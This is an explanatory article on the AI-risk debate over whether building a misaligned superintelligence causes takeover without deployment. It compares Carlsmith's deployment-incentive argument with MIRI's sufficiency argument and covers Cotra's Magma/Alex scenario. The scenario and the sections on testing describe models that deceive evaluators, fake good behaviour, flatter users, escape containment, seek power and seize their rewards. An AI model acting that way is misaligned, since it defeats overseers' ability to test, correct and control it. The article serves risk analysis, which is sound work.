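# The argument that building a superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe, whether or not anyone deploys it

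## Building, using and releasing an AI system

Some researchers expect a catastrophe if artificial intelligence becomes much more capable than people, in which AI systems permanently take power over humanity. Arguments for this conclusion often include a step explaining why anybody would deploy a dangerous system. Between 2022 and 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that this step hardly matters. They hold that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take control once it existed, whether or not its makers deployed it, and that if one developer refrained from building it, another would build it.

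To judge that claim, readers need to know something about how companies build and use AI systems. Much of this use happens before a system is released to the public, and some systems are never released.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially surpasses humans in all important abilities, including scientific, economic and military ones. This is close to the definition in *The Problem* (2024), an essay on MIRI's position. MIRI's minimum is something like a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. No such system exists yet. In November 2026 the Axios reporter Madison Mills wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the strongest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, had not crossed that kind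 of threshold. The models were still formidable, and an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense because it keeps playing towards a win whatever its opponent does.

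Misalignment also differs from incompetence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the difference with a system designed to make money on the stock market. If the system tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a price, it has failed without being misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour with the wrong aim. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation.

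Carlsmith worries about misaligned AI systems that try to get hold of more computers or to stop engineers from switching them off. He expects some systems to do this because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their simulated world, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. Plenty of misaligned systems would not seek power in this way or threaten anyone's future. For example, a system in charge of an electrical grid might, in certain storms, send power to one town and neglect another, which could still do real harm.

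The outcome that matters most here is takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot win back. Policy writers more often say "loss of control". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), that phrase typically refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI, although definitions vary and many writers never explain what they mean by control.

### From training to public release

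Developers and data workers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material. They then run the first phase of training, called pre-training, in which the model's internal settings adjust to fit billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second phase, post-training, shapes the model for its purpose. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards some results and penalises others.

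At this point only the developer's staff and contractors can alter or stop the system. In pre-training the system has almost nothing to act on, because it only processes the data it receives. Reinforcement learning gives it more to act on. For example, a model learning to write software has to run programs, so developers give it practice environments and wall these off from their other computers, which is called sandboxing.

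Evaluation overlaps with training, since developers alternate between post-training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests are fixed sets of problems, while in others a "red team" tries to provoke the system into bad behaviour. Outsiders have begun to get access at this stage. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let other groups assess its models during training and evaluation, having previously spoken of checks before launch. Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI. A system under test can act on whatever its testers include in the test, which ought to be little of consequence. It is less certain how much the tests reveal, because models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and then behave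 differently from how they would in real use.

An AI system moves from development to internal deployment when the developer's own staff start using it for useful work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees can often do more with the system than a customer could. They may rewrite its standing instructions, change the tools it connects to, or run a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The system can also do more, and may read the company's private code, start new training runs, and call on other AI systems.

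Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, went through this stage before any customer saw it. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before allowing its staff to use it widely as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights both that review and Anthropic's admission that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

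The model worked on research, security and training other models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concedes that it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, including planting weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low, partly because it had found no sign that the model had coherent dangerous goals.

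Companies use some AI systems only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced future systems would first be used inside the companies developing them. By August 2026, Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, data generation and agentic work. It had no plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

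In a limited release, selected outsiders get access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small set of customers for cybersecurity reasons. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which the company proposed to give defenders a head start on hackers. Outside users normally reach a system through an interface that the developer runs, logs and can close. They send the system requests and may connect it to their own software, which it can then act on. They cannot retrain it at will or look around the developer's servers.

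Public release gives everyone access to a system, usually with added restrictions. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. A developer can also publish a model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

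More people can use a system at each stage, but the system does not necessarily gain more access to other systems. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers or change the company's production systems, while an internal research system may be able to do both. This matters for a debate that Mills found inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees there no longer believe that the strongest models are safe to release, and some people propose keeping future ones for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

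### What counts as deployment

Carlsmith defines deployment broadly, as the point at which a system moves out of development and testing and into "a position of real-world influence", including influence through people who follow its instructions. By that definition, a model that writes a company's code and helps train its successor is already deployed, and public release is only one form of deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* likewise found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release.

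Carlsmith adds that deployment can be an ongoing process in which many separate decisions each give a system somewhat more influence. His example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that a few people could use at first and that more people later reached through an interface that OpenAI controlled. For simplicity, he still treats deployment as a single moment. That simplification leaves out more now than it did in 2021. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report on AI agents, which warns that these systems blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment. A company may make many small decisions, such as whether to let the system work overnight or change files without asking, and never face one large decision about whether to deploy.

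A system can also gain influence without anyone deciding to deploy it. A capable system might break out of its training environment, or reach the outside world some other way, and so acquire real-world power that nobody meant to grant. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment. Other things equal, he would still rather see a system misbehave before deployment than after, because developers can control it better then and it can do less damage.

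Unintentional deployment is easy to confuse with deception during testing, where a misaligned system behaves well until its developers, wrongly reassured, put it to use. Those developers decide to deploy the system, though on bad evidence, whereas unintentional deployment happens without anyone deciding on it. It is no longer hypothetical. Constantin mentions a breach in which OpenAI's own models broke containment and got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though these systems were well short of superintelligence.

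### Why the argument might need a deployment step

Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment by arguing that even if nobody knows how to make a technology safe, it doesn't follow that the technology will kill people. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, for example, there would not be constant crashes, because people would stop flying after the first accidents.

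He makes much the same argument about household robots. If developers could not give them the right goals, we should expect the robot industry to struggle rather than robots killing large numbers of cats. Developers have a financial reason to hold back unsafe products. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. Self-preservation is another reason for caution, since everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. Anyone arguing for catastrophe therefore needs to explain why people would deploy AI systems that are going to turn on them.

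According to the incentive argument, misaligned systems that look useful will be easier to build than aligned ones, and people will deploy them anyway for profit, power or a lead over competitors. In this scenario, some of those systems will seek power, and together they will end human control for good.

According to the sufficiency argument, a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause catastrophe even if nobody deployed it, because it would be misaligned and able to take control from wherever it was running. The argument also includes the claim that if one developer declined to build it, another would.

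The sufficiency argument holds that a superintelligence would not stay harmless just because nobody deployed it. MIRI's *The Problem* grants that people could in theory keep one harmless by burying it deep in the ground, with no network connection and no human contact. It objects that such a machine would be useless, and that people build AI because they want it to change the world and so give it the access it needs. This objection is about incentives, so the sufficiency argument shares more ground with the argument from incentives than their conclusions suggest. The two disagree about the many stages between complete isolation and release, in which companies train, test and use systems that they have not released.

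Carlsmith's report, made public in April 2021, includes deployment in its premises and has a chapter on why people would deploy such systems. The restatements by Yudkowsky and others at MIRI began the next year and give deployment little attention. *The Problem* states in the corresponding heading that it would be lethally dangerous to build superintelligences with the wrong goals, without mentioning deployment. The underlying idea is older than any of these texts. Carlsmith quotes a 2015 talk in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle forever, and concluded that the genie needs to be safe even after it gets out.

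## The argument from incentives to deploy

Carlsmith's report contains the most detailed version of the incentive argument. He estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He broke the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

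The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which can fall well short of superintelligence. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It can also predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it got more computing power or stopped its operators from switching it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but is not an APS system, because it models only the game.

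Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose, and he grants that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even collectively. That explains much of the attention he gives to deployment. To cause a catastrophe, a system that beats people at hacking and little else probably needs someone to put it to use in the world, and it may need many others like it. MIRI's writers instead start from a system that surpasses humans at everything important.

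### Six premises and their product

The names in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique by a philosopher who finds the case for the argument unconvincing. Carlsmith published the credences in 2021.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
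| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
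| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on the premises above it. The 40% for Disempowerment, for example, applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thinks that things would look dire by then but that humanity might still recover. The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which he rounds to 5%.

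He did not trust the figure much. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new credences for the separate premises. If the whole change had come from Alignment Difficulty, his credence in that premise would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

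Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". It covers several scenarios, including one in which a misaligned system that nobody finds attractive to deploy gets loose anyway. So his premises leave out the event that matters most to the sufficiency argument.

Deployment matters most to the premise Alignment Difficulty. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation. But the premise concerns only what he calls practical alignment, which depends on the situations the system actually meets once people put it to use. People can partly control those situations by limiting what the system can do, monitoring it, or keeping it to narrow work, so a system with dangerous tendencies might never act on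 them. He also doubts that deception will be very common, because a system has reason to fake good behaviour only if it cares about the future and stands to gain from deployment, and its makers will be watching for deception.

### Making the incentives certain

If the Incentives premise were certain, its probability would rise from 80% to 100%, and the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.4% (0.65 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.064). Changing this premise alone can't raise the total by more than a quarter, because Carlsmith was already fairly confident in it.

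His remaining doubt was mainly that planning and strategic awareness might not turn out to be very useful. Companies might automate most work with specialised systems that have neither. That looks less likely now. When Anthropic (2026) explained a change to its safety policy, it observed that large language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and could now browse the web, write and run code, and take several steps in a row without supervision.

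The name "Incentives" is slightly misleading for this debate, because the premise covers only the reasons to build. The reasons to deploy are part of Alignment Difficulty, which requires dangerous systems to look attractive, and Power-Seeking, which is about systems that people have deployed. Setting Alignment Difficulty to 1 raises the total to 12.8%, and setting Incentives to 1 as well raises it to 16.1%.

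Someone who thought any such system would take over once it existed could also set Power-Seeking and Disempowerment to 1, which leaves 0.65 × 0.95, or about 62%. This isn't MIRI's estimate, because MIRI's claim is about superintelligence, which is harder to build than an APS system. But it gives a rough idea of how much of Carlsmith's relative optimism comes from the steps between building a system and losing control to it.

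These substitutions are crude, because the premises depend on one another. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about the same total. It leaves out the premise about incentives, and he lowered the figure for Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35% because systems that nobody has much reason to build are less likely to look attractive to deploy. Taken literally, the two versions imply a 15% probability for Alignment Difficulty when incentives to build are weak, since 0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15. Carlsmith was rounding, so the 15% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Still, it suggests that strong incentives to build matter more to his argument than the increase from 5.1% to 6.4% indicates.

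Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps may also make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability and find it hard to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have come true. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and cites Yudkowsky, who calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. He answers that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Both points apply here, since the sufficiency argument is shorter than Carlsmith's partly because it drops the decision to deploy.

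### How the decision gets made

Carlsmith imagines a company or government with an APS system that is in fact misaligned. If they deploy it, it will eventually meet a situation in which it seeks power. They can deploy it, run more tests, retrain it or scrap the project. Why would they deploy it?

His answer has two parts, what the decision-makers believe and what they stand to gain or lose. If p is the probability they give to the system being aligned in practice, his diagram of the decision comes to something like this:

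value of deploying = p × (gains if it is aligned) + (1 − p) × (gains that come anyway − losses if it is misaligned)

In what Carlsmith calls a toy model, decision-makers deploy a system if the value of deploying it is higher than the value of the alternatives. He doesn't suppose that anyone actually does this calculation.

The probability p can be wrong, and in his example it is. The size of the error depends on how hard the decision-makers have looked for problems, how good their tools are, and how closely the tests resemble the conditions of actual use. It also depends on whether they have had alignment problems before, how well they reason, and whether the system has been deceiving them.

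The incentives to deploy are profit, power for the company or the country, cures for diseases, prestige and the excitement of discovery. Developers may also feel they have to keep up with a competitor, or want to stop somebody else from deploying a similar system first. They may hold back because unreliable products sell poorly, because they could face lawsuits or regulation, or because they fear for themselves, their families and everybody else.

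A system that will seek power in three years can make its owners a great deal of money in the first two. They may also expect any misbehaviour to be rare, or small enough to contain. So even people who strongly suspect that a system is misaligned may think it worth deploying.

### What tips the balance

Carlsmith picks out four factors that could tip such decisions the wrong way.

One incentive to deploy a potentially misaligned system is that the developer doesn't bear the full cost if things go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a company expects to gain $100 billion from a well-behaved system, gains nothing from a misaligned one, and counts its own ruin as a loss of $1 trillion. The company profits on average from deploying if the chance of misalignment is below about 9%. If the rest of the world would gain $1 trillion from a good system and lose $1,000 trillion to a bad one, it should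 want that chance to be below about 0.1%. Between those two thresholds, the company has a reason to deploy a system that everyone else has a reason to stop. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters don't pay for most of the harm they do.

Competition makes the problem worse. Alignment work takes time that a developer could spend making its systems more capable, so a developer that wants to be ahead may accept more risk, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. But Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first, and they don't all abandon safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market stop them. He regards it as an empirical question whether the same will be true of AI developers.

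Over time, more developers will also be able to build these systems, and they will differ in how careful they are, how optimistic they are about their own work, and which laws apply to them. Those who spend less on alignment may advance faster, which would leave the least cautious developers with the most powerful systems.

Carlsmith does not expect even reckless developers to deploy a system that obviously doesn't do what people want, because it would be useless to everyone. He worries about systems that do well in testing. Good results make a system tempting to deploy, but they can't show how it will behave in every situation it might meet afterwards.

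To illustrate this, he imagines that scientists have engineered a species of chimpanzee that is much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. If the rewards are right, the chimps will design vaccines, clean energy prototypes, and winning political or military strategies. But they don't care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power, if only to get more food and entertainment.

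Then a pandemic breaks out, and everyone knows the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, so it would be very hard not to use them. Someone else wants to win a Senate race, make a billion dollars, or get ahead of a rival army. People who refuse to use the chimps lose to people who use them. Each use gives the chimps a little more influence. They may have been cooperative and well contained at first, but they are now involved in affairs all over the world, some of which give them opportunities they didn't have in the laboratory.

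In the example, the scientists know from the start what the chimps might do. The chimps don't have to lie or escape, and they stay in the laboratory until people release them. Someone who accepts the sufficiency argument would question whether they would stay, since animals that much cleverer than their keepers might get out on their own. Carlsmith can allow for that possibility, as long as it is less likely than someone, somewhere, giving in to the temptation to release them.

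Deception is the remaining factor. Deployment would give a system with long-term goals more influence over the world, and so a better chance of achieving them. Such a system therefore has a reason to behave well in tests, make itself useful, and even appeal to its developers' ethical concerns about how they treat it. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to try this first and do it badly, like children telling lies that adults easily see through, so developers will know about the problem. But catching these systems is poor preparation for catching one that is much cleverer than its developers, and a deceptive system would want them to think they had already solved deception.

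Carlsmith thinks "the key risk" is that more and more people will feel drawn to deploy systems that have proved useful and seem to behave well. Some of those systems will be faking good behavior, and others will have behaved well in every test and will go wrong only when they encounter something new. He doesn't expect people to deploy misaligned systems that are obviously useless, though some systems might get out without anyone deciding to deploy them.

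### A company that races ahead

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) follows an imaginary company, Magma, as it trains and deploys a model called Alex. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people rating the results, until the model can do scientific research by itself.

Cotra assumes that AI companies race forward without pausing until their models could defeat all of humanity. She also assumes that the training method, which already exists in outline, keeps working as models get larger and tasks get harder. Her third assumption is that the companies make only a "naive" safety effort, working hard to make their models behave well from day to day but taking only the most basic precautions against an AI takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

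At first Magma keeps Alex on its own servers, where engineers can shut it down or go back to an earlier version. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and it learns what its raters like. Because the raters make mistakes, honest work doesn't always get the highest reward, so Alex learns to look safe at all times and to mislead people when that increases its reward. Then Magma deploys many copies to speed up research and technology. The world begins to change faster than people can follow, and their ratings reflect less and less of what Alex is really doing. Eventually Alex can do better by seizing control of its rewards, or of anything else it cares about, than by keeping people happy. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex will probably become more patient.

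Carlsmith leaves it rather open why dangerous systems would look attractive, but Cotra offers an explanation. A model that makes prejudiced remarks or deletes a customer's entire codebase is hard to sell, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix such faults, and ordinary training with human feedback can probably do so. The finished product then looks safe, but in Cotra's account the training does nothing to reduce the risk of a takeover, which is the most serious problem.

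The scenario still depends on deployment. Alex is just as deceitful on Magma's servers before deployment, but the damage it can do there is limited because Cotra assumes that the engineers can easily switch it off. She also assumes a fairly clean division between the laboratory and the world, though she expected no real division in practice, with companies training future models on the experience of current ones.

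Conversations about AI takeover tended to get stuck on how people would respond to warning signs, so Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and naive safety to see what would happen if people did very little, not because she believed them. She did expect somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to race ahead, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She thought people could coordinate to be more careful, but that it would take a lot of preparation.

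### How misaligned would these systems be?

Thorstad questions a claim he calls Misaligned Deployment, that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. He finds this easy to believe if slight misalignment is enough, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But nobody needs to fear that system, and the argument for catastrophe requires much more severe misalignment. The system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or care so much about something else that it would disempower humanity to get it.

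Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. They trained another to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were mostly simple systems with little understanding of what anybody wanted. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

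That is decent evidence that language models understand human values much better than the tomato-watering system did, but much weaker evidence about what they would do. A capable system with entirely different goals would also know which answer people hoped to hear, as Carlsmith's discussion of deception makes clear. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and maintains that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to lack the motivation has to argue for it. That seems fair, but a developer deciding whether to deploy also needs some reason to think the motivation is there, and a polite refusal is weak evidence that it is.

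The same 2024 paper mentions an objection to the Incentives premise, that nobody with the means to build such systems would have strong reasons to do so. The 2026 paper leaves this objection off its list. The objection would be hard to defend now, because several well-funded companies are competing to build more capable agents.

### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

None of the systems that companies have deployed so far has tried to take over the world, so there is no direct test of Carlsmith's account. But his claims about how developers decide can be compared with their actual decisions.

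On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models specifically discourage this sort of behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model which "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

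OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its launch checks, and it used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It chose to go by the users' approval despite the testers' misgivings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

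This is very close to the decision Carlsmith described. The model was modestly misaligned and attractive to deploy, and the evidence in its favour was misleading. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. The same kind of rating was also among the measures in its user trials. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased, even if it isn't scheming.

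The aftermath is less worrying. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold back a launch. Recovery was easy because the model did nothing to prevent it. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe depends on systems that would try to prevent recovery, and the GPT-4o episode provides no evidence about such systems.

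Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity grounds, but it still let outside organisations use the model, so the decision is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced on 7 April that selected Google Cloud customers could use it too. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model and its tests in detail. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model that it wasn't offering commercially.

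So a developer can turn down sales for the sake of safety, at least for a while. Anthropic never meant to restrict models this capable permanently. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, quoted the company's stated aim of eventually letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". Access then widened quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that about 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing, and by 9 June the public could use Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

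This episode counts only partly against Carlsmith. It shows that fear of misuse can delay a launch by a couple of months, but it is weaker evidence about whether fear of misalignment would do the same. Anthropic was mainly worried about people using the model to attack computer systems. Safeguards on what customers can ask for are a reasonable answer to that, but they do little about a model with goals of its own. Anthropic was also using Mythos Preview inside the company throughout, which already counts as deployment in Carlsmith's sense and is the kind of use that would matter most if the model were misaligned.

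In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which people widely understood as a promise to stop training and deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, according to Semafor.

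Carlsmith listed the need to keep up with competitors among the reasons for deploying a risky system, and here a developer gives it as a reason for changing its policy. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was preparing for a choice and had not yet knowingly deployed something it considered unacceptably dangerous. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote contained an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version of the policy, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections.

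Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, agree that the collective problem is real. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They are less troubled than some critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They also describe a side effect of the old policy that complicates Carlsmith's model. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy could oblige it to introduce very expensive protections, or even to stop. This gave the company a reason not to decide that, whereas Carlsmith treats what developers believe and what they stand to gain as separate inputs. The incentive could influence the decision because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests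 of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It also found that slower studies were out of date by the time they finished. It says that it took the cautious view in such cases and put the protections in place, but a less careful company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

### Would fear of ruin stop them?

The obvious objection to this argument is that self-preservation would deter people from deploying a dangerous system. If the system took over the world, the people who released it would lose everything along with the rest of us, perhaps within days, whereas an oil company's executives suffer little from the carbon their company emits, and not until much later.

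Carlsmith names the threat of personal harm as one of his reasons for giving Alignment Difficulty only 40%, so his 5% already allows for it. But he doesn't think fear of that harm is enough to prevent deployment, because it only deters people who believe there is a danger, and the decision-makers in his account may sincerely think their system is safe. Any single deployment may also add very little to the total risk. Even if each developer is right that its own system probably won't cause a disaster, a hundred developers reasoning the same way can make a disaster quite likely.

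He adds that people sometimes knowingly risk their lives for money, glory, their country, an ideology or even scientific discovery. He expects that some would knowingly accept a real chance of their own death or permanent loss of power, though probably not an overwhelming one, if the prize were big enough or a war were going badly.

Anthropic's new policy illustrates another weakness in the objection. Fear gives a developer a reason to hold back only if holding back would make the developer safer. If it expects its rivals to go ahead regardless, it faces much the same danger either way, and it loses whatever influence it had if it stops. The policy's exceptions are cases where a delay could reduce the risk. Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to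 match them.

The objection is strongest when the danger is obvious to everyone. If a system had openly tried to seize power in testing, its developers would have little doubt about what it might do next, and competitors would share an interest in avoiding systems like it. Carlsmith largely agrees, which is why he worries more about systems that pass their tests.

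## How the claim was stated from 2022 to 2025

Most of what Carlsmith wrote about temptation assumes that a dangerous system can't cause a catastrophe until somebody deploys it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, does not assume this. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. MIRI's website has a copy with a newer introduction. Over the next three years he and his colleagues restated the case in a magazine article, a set of premises, an institutional essay and a popular book. The versions differ in how certain they sound and in how much their arguments depend on there being rival developers.

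### *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky says the danger begins when people first operate a system clever enough to be dangerous. He calls this the "first critical try", and he says the system's alignment must already be right by then because a failure kills everyone. Operating a system is a much weaker condition than deploying it, since developers operate a model whenever they test it. Yudkowsky lists five examples of systems this capable, and only the first needs permission to do the dangerous thing. Others get onto the internet without authorisation, or need only a two-way channel to a human, whether or not anybody approved it.

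He also argues that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, he thinks they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

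Another option is to build AI but use it only for things that seem safe, which is close to Carlsmith's idea of controlling the situations a system is put in. Yudkowsky complains that people suggest restricted use to him all the time. He sometimes answers that the proposed task would require a kind of thinking that is itself unsafe. More often, he answers that one developer's restraint won't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one wouldn't stop the rival. This second objection would apply even if the restrictions worked.

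In *AGI Ruin*, how developers use an aligned system matters a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks others would soon build AGI too, so the first developers with an aligned system would have to do something drastic with it to stop them. He calls this a "pivotal use". His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't advocate it and chose it to indicate roughly how powerful the system would need to be. On this view, keeping a misaligned system in the laboratory does little good, and leaving an aligned one there unused could be fatal because someone else could then build a misaligned one.

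Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he claims that people won't manage even that in time, without being able to retry, on the current path or "any other pathway we can easily jump to".

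### The article in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that he hadn't signed it because he thought it asked for too little.

He wrote that "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" in anything like current circumstances is that everybody on Earth dies. He called this the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. He again allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but said this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". He thought the work could very reasonably take thirty years or more.

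Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently intelligent AI won't stay confined to computers for long. His article doesn't discuss deployment. He also reported that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. He called this a collective action problem and wanted everyone else to help the industry solve it by stopping large training runs worldwide.

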